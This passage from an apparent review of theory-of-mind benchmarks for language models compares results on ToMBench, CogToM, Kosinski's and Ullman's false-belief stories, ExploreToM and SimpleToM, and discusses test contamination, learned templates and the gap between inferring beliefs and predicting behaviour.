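| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

Memorised answers probably don't explain GPT-4's results, since it did about as well on new stories that the researchers wrote to the same pattern.

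The last row is strange because the best model did badly on faux pas, while the model that was worst at most other things scored higher than people. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 correctly identified that Jill would be hurt, but it usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew.

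Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might fail to infer what Lisa knew, infer several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or identify the most likely one but avoid committing to it. To test these, they changed the question to ask whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every story right, which supports the third explanation.

However, "didn't know" was the right answer to every story, so a model that always gave that answer would also get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote new stories, each in three versions. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know in one version, suggested that they did in another, and gave no indication in the third. GPT-4's answers shifted with the version, as people's did, and expressed uncertainty in 42 of 90 neutral cases. LLaMA2's answers were much the same whether the story was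 neutral or implied that the speaker knew. Its high score on the original test probably came from a bias towards answering "didn't know".

Strachan and colleagues call GPT-4's behaviour "hyperconservatism" and suggest that it comes from training meant to stop models making things up. The experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 is cautious, but the cause is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains its models. It's also debatable whether GPT-4 was wrong, because the story does leave out what Lisa knew, and models score higher for assuming the obvious.

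ToMBench's faux pas question offers only "knows" and "does not know", so a model cannot lose marks by hedging. Models did relatively well on the benchmark's faux pas task, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the number of two-option questions.

### CogToM: 46 paradigms

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is much broader than ToMBench. It has 46 task paradigms and 8,513 questions, each in Chinese and English. It covers 36 abilities, including the perception group that ToMBench left out.

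GPT-5.1 wrote most of the questions and proposed answers to them, working from five to ten sets of examples that the researchers wrote for each task. Two graduate students then independently answered each question and flagged bad ones, and another expert revised or removed questions where the answers conflicted. The checking and labelling involved 49 people. GPT-5.1 is also one of the 22 models tested, so it may have an advantage on the questions it wrote.

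Some of CogToM's stories closely follow ToMBench's. In one, six-year-old Xiaohong wants to go to the amusement park, but her father thinks it will be too noisy. The correct answer in CogToM is that she should look up what parks have done to reduce noise, such as putting in soundproof walls. Suggesting a quieter day would address his objection just as well, and most six-year-olds would just tell him how much they want to go. Answer keys like this one may partly explain why the students in ToMBench scored only 70% on persuasion, their lowest result on any task.

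Each model had to give only the letter of its answer, without any reasoning. Tong and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in different positions and averaged the results. This is stricter than ToMBench's method, which gives a model that picks the right answer in three of five orders full marks for the question instead of 60%.

Models from 2023 such as Llama 2 scored about 45% to 55%. By late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On emotions, desires and non-literal language, most models' scores were mostly between 80% and 95%. The average was about 95% on Multiple Desires, in which the model has to remember what an interrupted character was planning to do.

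These tasks remained harder:

- Perception was by far the worst, with a median of about 20%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The model has to say what someone in a different position can see.
- A task about objects that take two senses to recognise had an average of about 50%. The two students agreed on only 71% of the draft questions, so the task may be confusing for people too.
- Second-order false beliefs and stories with an unexpected outcome came out about 15 points below first-order false beliefs.
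- The average was about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task, in which the model has to hand someone the food that they like.

The perception result deserves some caution. GPT-5.1 couldn't produce usable questions for one of the two perception tasks, so the researchers took five examples and used a script to swap in different objects. The resulting 300 questions are variations on only five puzzles, so a model that can't solve one puzzle will probably get all its variations wrong.

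### Do models learn in the same order as children?

Children first understand that other people like different things, then that people know only what they have seen or heard about, and later that people can have false beliefs or hide their feelings. Tong and colleagues arranged six tasks in roughly this order, from infancy to about age six. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, generally did better on the tasks children learn later, scoring 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%.

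GPT-5.1 got 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether a model can tell if people know about things they have had no chance to see. Tong and colleagues relate this gap to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa. They conclude that models imitate theory of mind by learning patterns in text, without the grounding in perception that children have.

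Turning a test for toddlers into text changes the task. In the original yummy-yucky experiment, an adult makes a face at one food and smiles at another, then holds out a hand for more. In CogToM's version, the model reads that it loves cookies and that Ayaka finds them disgusting but enjoys broccoli, then has to choose what to give her. Toddlers have to set aside a real preference, while the model has to imagine having one. A weak model that scores 5%, far below guessing, is probably picking the food that "you" like. This is a mistake about other people's preferences, but it could also come from following the prompt too literally.

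A third battery suggests that the weakness in perception depends heavily on the task. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a picture-book test for children and contains 591 illustrated stories with 1,976 questions. The model answers in its own words as the story unfolds and is scored on joint accuracy. GPT-5.4 got every perception story right without pictures when the text contained everything needed, but it scored 53.6% when it needed the pictures, compared with 68.8% for people.

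The strongest models beat people overall, but Meta's two Llama models did much worse. On stories whose questions could be answered from the text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and people scored 76.1%. Another model marked the answers, and the human sample covered only part of the benchmark. Chen and colleagues think people sometimes overlooked details or read too much into the stories.

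Even Claude had trouble with stories that required it to combine beliefs and desires. For example, Leo asks for a race car, then shouts that he would prefer a robot, but his mother doesn't hear him. The cars have sold out, so she buys the robot and apologises that the shop didn't have the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised when he opens the bag because he thought she had heard him, and so took her to mean that the robots were gone. Claude got 57.1% of such stories right without pictures, and people got 25%.

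### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

CogToM bans reasoning, so its results don't show how much reasoning would help. Gong and colleagues compared nine models on ToMBench, Hi-ToM and ToMATO. ToMATO's questions are about the thoughts and feelings of characters played by language models in conversation with each other. Each cell gives the reasoning model's score first.

| Reasoning model / ordinary model | ToMBench | ToMATO | Hi-ToM |
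|---|---|---|---|
| o3 / GPT-4o | **81.8%** / 79.7% | 81.7% / **82.2%** | **74.7%** / 60.7% |
| o4-mini / GPT-4o | **80.3%** / 79.7% | 79.2% / **82.2%** | 54.7% / **60.7%** |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | **80.1%** / 76.3% | 74.9% / **78.2%** | 54.9% / **69.4%** |
| Qwen3-32B with / without reasoning | **77.5%** / 75.4% | 71.4% / **73.2%** | **68.0%** / 58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B with / without reasoning | **72.9%** / 67.4% | 64.8% / **70.5%** | 48.1% / **55.8%** |

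Reasoning helped every time on ToMBench but never on ToMATO. Gong and colleagues argue that models overthink social questions. Most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were very long, and o3's score fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at its highest.

The limit on output length may explain some of this. The researchers capped most outputs at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of them could be answers that were cut off. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its Hi-ToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That is consistent with overthinking, but also with the model having hit the limit before.

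The answer options also seem to affect scores. Without them, DeepSeek-R1's Hi-ToM score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning did slightly worse. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models went through the options and tried to justify them instead of working through the story.

### Does the average measure one ability?

Strachan and colleagues describe theory of mind as a set of connected notions rather than a single one, so an average score depends on which ones are tested. ToMBench gives each task equal weight, so 100 persuasion questions count as much as 600 false-belief questions. CogToM's scores would be much higher without the 18 tasks that its researchers count as new, because models already get most of the older ones right.

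In the ToMBench paper, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that fails one task lacks a general theory of mind. This seems too strict, since the students they tested got 70% on persuasion. But a high average doesn't show a general ability either, and some of the questions included in it hardly involve minds. "Where is the sweatshirt now?" counts towards ToMBench's belief score, although a model could answer it without knowing that Han Meimei had left the room. The Sally-Anne test uses this kind of question as a control.

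A large spread between tasks doesn't prove that the abilities are separate, since the tasks also differ in difficulty, format and the quality of their answer keys. The most striking differences in Strachan and colleagues' results came largely from response habits, as GPT-4 tended not to commit to an answer and LLaMA2 tended to attribute ignorance to characters. It would be better to test whether models that do well on one task also tend to do well on the others, after controlling for general reading and instruction-following ability. The newer models tested on CogToM did better on most tasks, but this could reflect general progress rather than specifically social progress.

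The separate scores are more useful than the average for choosing a model. GPT-5.1's 96% on hidden emotions is weak evidence of whether it will keep track of the fact that a colleague hasn't seen an email, and its 62% on See-Know is a reason to test this.

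## What happens to scores when the stories are altered

A model can answer a false-belief question correctly in several ways. It may have inferred what the character knows, been trained on the same story and its answer, or learned that in such stories the person who was away always looks in the old place.

Researchers try to tell these apart by changing a detail and asking again. If Ruth's bicycle becomes a pram, the answer should stay the same, because she will still look for it in the hallway. If she sees Marek wheel the bicycle out, the answer should change. A model that tracks what Ruth knows will get both versions right, while one that has only learned the usual ending will still answer "hallway" after the second change.

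### Kosinski's claim and its controls

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language, based on results from 40 false-belief tasks. Half of the tasks involve an object that someone moves while its owner is away, and the other half involve a container with a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what is in the bag (popcorn) and another about what Sam tells a friend she has found (chocolate).

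The first version of the study had only false-belief stories, so a model could pass by assuming the character is always wrong. After criticism from reviewers, Kosinski added three controls to each task in which the character is right. In the popcorn task's controls, Sam looks inside the bag first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. To solve one task, a model must complete all 16 sentences correctly. This is a strict form of joint accuracy, which tossing a coin for each sentence would achieve once in 65,536 tries on average.

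| | First version | Reworded stories | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003, November 2022) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95% | Not given | 75% |

The older model lost most of its earlier success, but GPT-4 still solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of the container tasks and 60% of those with a moved object. Kosinski compares GPT-4's overall score to the performance of six-year-olds, although studies of children rarely score so strictly.

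Kosinski also found that models' scores on the two types of task correlated at 0.98, and took this as a sign that one ability lies behind both. But the 11 models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and later models were better at nearly everything, so general progress would produce a similar correlation.

### One changed sentence

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of the original tasks and made small changes that should reverse the answer. Here is one of them:

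- **Before:** Sam can't see into the bag of popcorn, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 says she believes it is full of chocolate, with a probability of 99%. This is correct.
- **After:** The bag is made of transparent plastic, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 still says she believes it is full of chocolate, with a probability of 95%.

A second question about the transparent bag asked what Sam is delighted to have found. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, at 58%. Ullman first reported that the model got this question wrong too, but later traced that result to an extra space in the prompt. The correction also counts against the model, because an extra space shouldn't change its answer about what Sam believes.

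Ullman argues that failures on altered stories should outweigh a good average score. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and a score of 99% would be misleading.

Ullman's eight altered stories are a small sample. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied his changes across Kosinski's tasks and produced 183 items. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles, since newer models may have trained on Ullman's paper. They tested four models that reason before answering: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. The last column of the table shows the average of these four models' scores, which include half marks for partly right answers.

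| Alteration | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong answer | GPT-4: accuracy | Reasoning models: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misleading label** | | | |
| The container is transparent | 95% | – | 94% |
| The character can't read | 98% | – | 81% |
| A trusted friend has said what is inside | 97% | – | 94% |
| The character wrote the label | 87% | – | 88% |
| **Moved object** | | | |
| Both containers are transparent | 94% | 0% | 13% |
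| The object is *on* the containers, not *in* them | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| The owner hears about the move | 97% | 83.3% | 100% |
| The question is about the person who moved it | 99% | 68.8% | – |

GPT-4 got 97.5% of the unaltered moved-object stories right, but none when the containers became transparent or the object sat on top of them. An older model, davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two changes. Shapira and colleagues suggest that stories in which everybody is right about everything are rare in training data because people seldom write down the obvious. Davinci-002 may also have often just named the object's real location, which is correct in both altered versions. The percentages for single alterations are rough because there were only 73 moved-object items in total.

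The alterations were part of a larger study of 15 models on six tests. The best result was 96%, on a set of short stories about two triangles and a circle. GPT-4 scored 27% on a faux pas test, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. GPT-3.5 scored about 70% on ToMi overall but 46% on its false-belief questions. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models had some ability but relied on shortcuts, and that a model that fails even one such test does not have theory of mind in general. The evidence for shortcuts is good, but people would also fail the all-or-nothing standard, which is the same one the ToMBench team proposed.

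By 2026, most of the failures with labels had disappeared. Reasoning seems to have helped. Claude scored 100% on the label stories with reasoning and 69% without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, writes "nike shoes" on it and reads what he wrote. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes there are shoes inside, but changed its answer to toys when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding.

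Rearranging the containers also no longer causes trouble, at least for GPT-5. In the false-belief experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-4o sometimes picked whichever container now stood where the correct one had been.

Models have continued to fail when the container is transparent or when "on" replaces "in". De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are trivial only to someone who can picture the room. They may be right, but each model had only two scores per alteration, and the wording of such stories should be examined more closely.

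### Are the altered stories fair?

In Ullman's version with "on", John puts a cat on a basket and goes to school. Mark then moves it onto a box and goes to work. John comes home and looks around the room, and the question is where he thinks the cat is. The expected answer is on the box, because John can see it there. But the cat may have moved by itself, and if John could see it, he wouldn't need to look for it. The story also ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which suggests that he is about to make a mistake.

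Some other items have similar problems. The glass chest story never mentions John looking at anything, though Ullman reports that GPT-3.5 still failed when he added that John looks carefully around the room. The version where Mark phones to say that he is going to move the cat still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened.

Ullman did not test people on the altered stories, so we can't tell from that study how many would answer correctly. People do make mistakes on simple stories, including the illustrated ones in CoMMET.

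Kosinski replies that failures need as much scrutiny as successes. Children from poor families once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was, and a model might fail Ullman's stories because it doesn't understand transparency. Kosinski adds that a few failed examples can't show that an ability is absent, just as a few white swans can't show that there are no black ones. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) offers some support, since models did significantly better when the stories spelled out inferences that people usually make for themselves. In the popcorn story, that could mean adding that Sam sees the popcorn through the plastic.

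These are good reasons not to conclude from Ullman's stories that a model has no theory of mind, but they don't explain the whole pattern. Someone who slips occasionally or finds a story ambiguous will still get some answers right. GPT-4 got none right, although guessing between the two containers would have given it about half. It therefore made the same mistake every time, giving the answer to the unaltered story. The regatta argument also doesn't work for the 2026 models, which scored 94% when the labelled container was transparent and so must have learned what transparency means.

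### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

Ullman and Shapira and colleagues chose their alterations by hand. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built a program, ExploreToM, that looks for hard stories automatically. It works like this:

1. A language model invents a setting, with names, rooms, objects, containers and topics of conversation.
2. The program builds a plot from a fixed set of actions. Characters can enter, leave, move an object to another container or room, change it (by salting an apple, say), chat, or tell others what has happened, either privately or in front of everyone. Each action comes with conditions, so nobody can enter a room they are already in.
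3. After every action, the program updates its record of what is true, what each character believes, and what each believes about the others. If Beth salts an apple while Diane secretly watches, then Diane knows it is salted, but Beth doesn't know that Diane knows.
4. The program turns this record into questions with answers, and the model under test tries to answer them.
5. The program extends the unfinished plots that look most promising, adding three actions at a time, and tests the model again.

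To choose which plots to extend, ExploreToM uses A\*, a standard search method that gives each unfinished plot s a cost and prefers the lowest:

$$f(s)=g(s)+h(s),\qquad h(s)=\alpha\,(1-p)$$

Here g(s) is the model's accuracy on questions about the plot so far, and p is the share of 50 random continuations that meet the user's requirements, such as having exactly three characters. Sclar and colleagues set α to 0.1, so accuracy matters most. Suppose the model gets 40% on one plot and half of that plot's continuations meet the requirements. The sum is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. For a plot on which the model gets 70%, the sum is at least 0.70, so the program extends the first plot.

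Across 18 combinations of allowed actions, the lowest accuracies were 0% for Llama-3.1-70B and 9% for GPT-4o, which reached 77% on another combination. The lowest scores are partly a result of the search, because the program kept stories that the model got wrong. Even a model that guessed at random would score badly on stories selected this way. Testing a model on stories chosen because a different model got them wrong is a better measure. GPT-4o got 68% on the stories found with Llama and 74% on those found with Mixtral, a third model. Those scores are much higher than 9%, but still poor for short stories with clear answers. The answer key seems sound, since a human check of 100 questions agreed with it on 99%.

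Many of the errors had little to do with beliefs. Sclar and colleagues separated questions whose answer depends on which character is asked about from questions every character would answer the same way. GPT-4o scored 58% on the first kind and 37% on the second, which require only keeping track of events. This fits the results on Hi-ToM, where models did almost perfectly once they followed a procedure for tracking who had seen what.

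### A skill or a generator?

Sclar and colleagues then used ExploreToM to make training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 79,700 questions with answers and tested it on five other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM, stories that a language model wrote from templates | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM, stories whose characters have personalities and motives (F1 score, out of 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
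| FANToM, conversations that some characters partly miss | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The 27-point gain on ToMi may reflect the model learning how story-generating programs produce their answers rather than a new skill. ToMi's stories use only three actions (entering, leaving and moving an object), and ExploreToM's language includes all of them. Ullman worried about this in 2023 and declined to publish a generator of altered stories, because models could train on its output and get better at the test without anyone learning what they had understood.

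Some results suggest that the model learned more than a set of endings. It did well on stories with more characters and events than its training stories had. The gain on Hi-ToM is more impressive, because Hi-ToM's questions go up to the fourth order and ExploreToM's stop at the second. The improvement also doesn't seem to come just from learning the answer format, because it depended on how much of the training data required tracking different beliefs.

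However, the gains shrank as the test stories became less like the training stories. Scores rose by only six points on BigToM and not at all on FANToM. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to length, since its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens and their training examples stopped at 300. The simplest explanation for all five results is that the model learned a procedure for tracking who saw which event, and can use it when a short story states the events plainly. That skill is useful, but a score of 95% on ToMi after this training is little evidence of how the model would handle a hint or a lie.

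### Leaked items and learned templates

A test item has leaked if the model saw that item in training. A model has a learned template if it has learned the usual plot from many stories, and perhaps from textbooks about the Sally-Anne test, and can apply it to a new story.

Leaks are easier to detect. Researchers can ask a model to recite a test, as the ToMBench team did with the Sally-Anne story, or compare its scores on published and newly written items. They can also prevent leaks by keeping the items private or by generating new ones for each test, as ExploreToM can. A research assistant wrote the original versions of Kosinski's stories in August 2021, and the tested models were trained on data collected before September 2021, so GPT-4's score on those tasks is unlikely to come from leaked items.

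A model could still answer new items by following a template. Shapira and colleagues point out that Kosinski's stories match almost phrase for phrase, even when one is about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" and another is about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". To detect a template, researchers have to keep the familiar plot and change a detail that reverses the answer, as Kosinski's controls and Ullman's alterations do. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the originals and 0% with transparent containers, as we would expect from a model that relies on a template. The reasoning of the 2026 models sometimes includes remarks such as "this is a classic example of a false belief test". A model that recognises the test could copy its usual answer, although recognition alone doesn't show that it did.

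In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, as it handled false-belief stories. They found components in its middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components did this for outdated photographs, as in Zaitchik's Polaroid test, and in tasks that don't use natural language. Memorising the Sally-Anne plot would not explain this. But the result also means that mechanisms that aren't specific to reasoning about minds can do much of the processing needed for a right answer. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms that are.

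### Replacing the story with a game

Another way to get around templates is to drop the familiar plot entirely. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model play a word game. A tailor and a surgeon each see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and win if they choose the same one without communicating. They need to find a Schelling point, an option that stands out to each player as the one the other will choose. The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

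| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It suits both jobs |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon can't adapt to an unknown partner, so the tailor must |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

In every version, both players know who knows what. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten sets of words, with and without instructions to reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the other models made it only 20% to 30% of the time, often because the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches" and ignored what the surgeon didn't know. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

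When neither player knew the other's job, most models almost never made the expected choice unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that instruction. With it, most models still made the expected choice in only 10% to 30% of games. In some games, the models correctly described what both players knew but still chose badly.

Rocca and colleagues suggest that earlier high scores may partly reflect familiar plots. The game is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can reason about what a partner knows without a familiar plot. It is weaker evidence that the other models had relied on such plots, because most of them were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and the game also requires strategy and knowledge of word associations. No people have played it yet, and "bicycle" may not be the obvious choice, since two strangers could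 just as well choose "stitches", which goes with both "scalpel" and "fabric".

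## Knowing what someone believes versus predicting what they will do

In Rocca and colleagues' word game, some models correctly described what both players knew but then chose the wrong word. Psychologists distinguish explicit theory of mind, the ability to say what someone believes, from applied theory of mind, the ability to use that belief to predict or judge what the person does.

### Three questions about a can of Pringles

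*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) has three matched questions for each of its two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier.

- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Judgment: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

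Every question has two options, so guessing gets 50%. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "believes", which a model could use as clues, so the model has to know, for example, that nobody can see into a Pringles can.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude models wrote 3,600 of these stories. They cover ten situations in which someone lacks information, such as buying second-hand goods with hidden flaws. Three crowd workers checked each story, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three approved on every point.

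The explicit-to-applied gap is a model's accuracy on the mental-state questions minus its accuracy on the other two types. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, write it as:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}}(M,B)=\text{acc}(M,B_E)-\text{acc}(M,B_A)$$

Here M is the model, B<sub>E</sub> is the set of explicit questions in benchmark B, and B<sub>A</sub> is the set of applied ones. A gap near zero can mean that the model does well on both sets or badly on both, so the two accuracies matter as well.

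Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, of which GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest. The last column here follows from their scores:

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% | 63 |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% | 46 |
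| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 28 |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% | 24 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character didn't know, but it mispredicted what the character would do in more than a third of the stories. Newer models weren't reliably better. OpenAI's o1-preview outscored both o1, released three months later, and GPT-5, so these scores are a poor basis for predicting how models from late 2026 would do. People answered the questions for 50 of the stories, and their accuracy varied much less across the three types of question.

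The mental-state scores may overstate the models' understanding. The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" would get 100%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on these questions, while a model from the same family with three times as many parameters scored 62.1%. The smaller model's high score seems to reflect a tendency to answer "no" more than an understanding of mental states. The larger models probably do understand that Mary can't see the mould, but SimpleToM has no control stories in which she can see it to test this.

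Gu and colleagues also tried to help three of the models. When they told GPT-4o to think step by step, its behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 62.8%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning focused on the danger and assumed that the neighbour knew or suspected there was a snake.

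Putting the model's own answer to the mental-state question into the prompt helped more. GPT-4o then scored 82.8% on predicting behaviour, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Adding an instruction to think carefully about what each person is aware of brought all three models' averages over the whole benchmark to at least 94%.

### Missing ability or unused ability?

Saxena and colleagues studied this gap in three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.5% on SimpleToM, close to chance, but it scored 99.4% on questions about mental states, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment.

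| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Behaviour with reminder | Judgment | Judgment with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 63.2% | 26.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 3.1% | 17.6% |

Gu and colleagues got quite different results from Saxena and colleagues for the same Llama model: 88.1% on mental states, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment. The scoring method may be the reason. Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of each option and counted the most probable option as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer. The two results for judgment differ by 28 points, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact size of any model's gap.

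Two hypotheses could explain the gap between models' ability to infer what someone believes and their ability to predict what that person will do. The capacity-limitation hypothesis is that models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action. The latent-competence hypothesis is that they have the relevant knowledge but don't use it consistently. Closing the gap would require more capable models under the first hypothesis and better ways of prompting existing models under the second.

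To test these, the researchers tried three kinds of help: the reminder, answered example questions in the prompt, and a short burst of training just before each test question. The training made three small updates to a set of added parameters, using the same answered examples, and the researchers reset the parameters before the next question. For Llama, behaviour accuracy changed as follows:

- No help: 28.9%
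- Training: 37.1%
- Reminder: 63.2%
- One answered example: 66.0%
- Reminder and training: 69.7%

Such large gains from so little help seem to favour latent competence, but the reminder supplies part of the reasoning by pointing out that the character's knowledge matters. An answered example might just teach the model to pick the option that suits an ignorant character, which is always correct in SimpleToM. The example also lowered Llama's judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so whatever the model learned from it didn't carry over to a closely related question. Saxena and colleagues accept that recovery doesn't prove the model had the knowledge from the start.

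Failing to recover doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability either. On Hi-ToM, the short training left Qwen's score unchanged at 40.7%, but examples with answers raised it to 60.6%.

The other two benchmarks in the study are OpenToM and DynToM. In one OpenToM story, Amir likes scarves and sees Diego move a scarf from a basket to a donation bin. Saxena and colleagues classify the question "What is Amir's attitude to this?" as explicit and the question "From Amir's perspective, how has the basket's fullness changed?" as applied.

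DynToM follows two characters through five scenes. In one example, a hotel employee called Henry suspects some guests, finds out they are on a scavenger hunt, and later catches a colleague manipulating the inventory records. An explicit question is about what Henry believes in the first scene, and an applied one is about how his belief changes over all five.

| Gap, in points | SimpleToM | OpenToM | DynToM |
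|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9 | 5.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.0 | 8.5 | −7.3 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 63.6 | −0.8 | 4.9 |

The gap is consistently large only on SimpleToM. On OpenToM and DynToM, models scored low on both types of question, so the lack of a consistently large gap doesn't show that they applied beliefs well. GPT-oss got 13.0% on DynToM, where guessing would get about 14%. OpenToM and DynToM also lack matched questions. For example, how full a basket is has little to do with how Amir will behave. SimpleToM is the best of the three for measuring the gap, but a habit of giving the same answer can also contribute most to the gap there.

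DynToM also tested models with a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for every scene. Qwen's overall score rose only from 35.7% to 42.2%, and Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0%. A reminder fixed many of Llama's errors about Mary and her chips, but these models seem to have trouble comparing mental states over time even when they are given all of them.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

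*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for models that interact with someone repeatedly. It defines literal theory of mind as the ability to predict what a partner will do, and functional theory of mind as the ability to adapt to that partner. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "knowing-doing gap".

They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the number of points a player loses by not playing the best response to this particular partner:

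$$\Delta_{\text{functional}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

T is the number of rounds, r<sub>t</sub> is the player's reward in round t, and r<sub>t</sub><sup>*</sup> is what the best possible player would have earned.

In their simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is always paper, and a player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1 point per round. The researchers also asked the models to predict the partner's moves, and calculated what the models' regret would have been if they had acted on those predictions.

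| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 predicted the partner's move over 90% of the time but played only slightly better than chance. The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, played almost perfectly but was bad at predicting the partner's moves.

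Riemer and colleagues conclude that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken". In rock, paper, scissors, we can assume that a person who expects rock will play paper, so we only need to ask what they expect, but we can't assume this of a model. One objection is that random play is the standard game-theoretic solution to the game, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that random play protects against the worst possible opponent but wastes points against the real one, who always plays the same move.

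They also concede that prediction is enough when a person only wants the model's insight and will make the decision themselves, so "broken" seems too strong as a general verdict. ToMBench and similar benchmarks are still useful for comparing how well models answer questions about people, but the scores are weak evidence of how a model will treat someone it works with.

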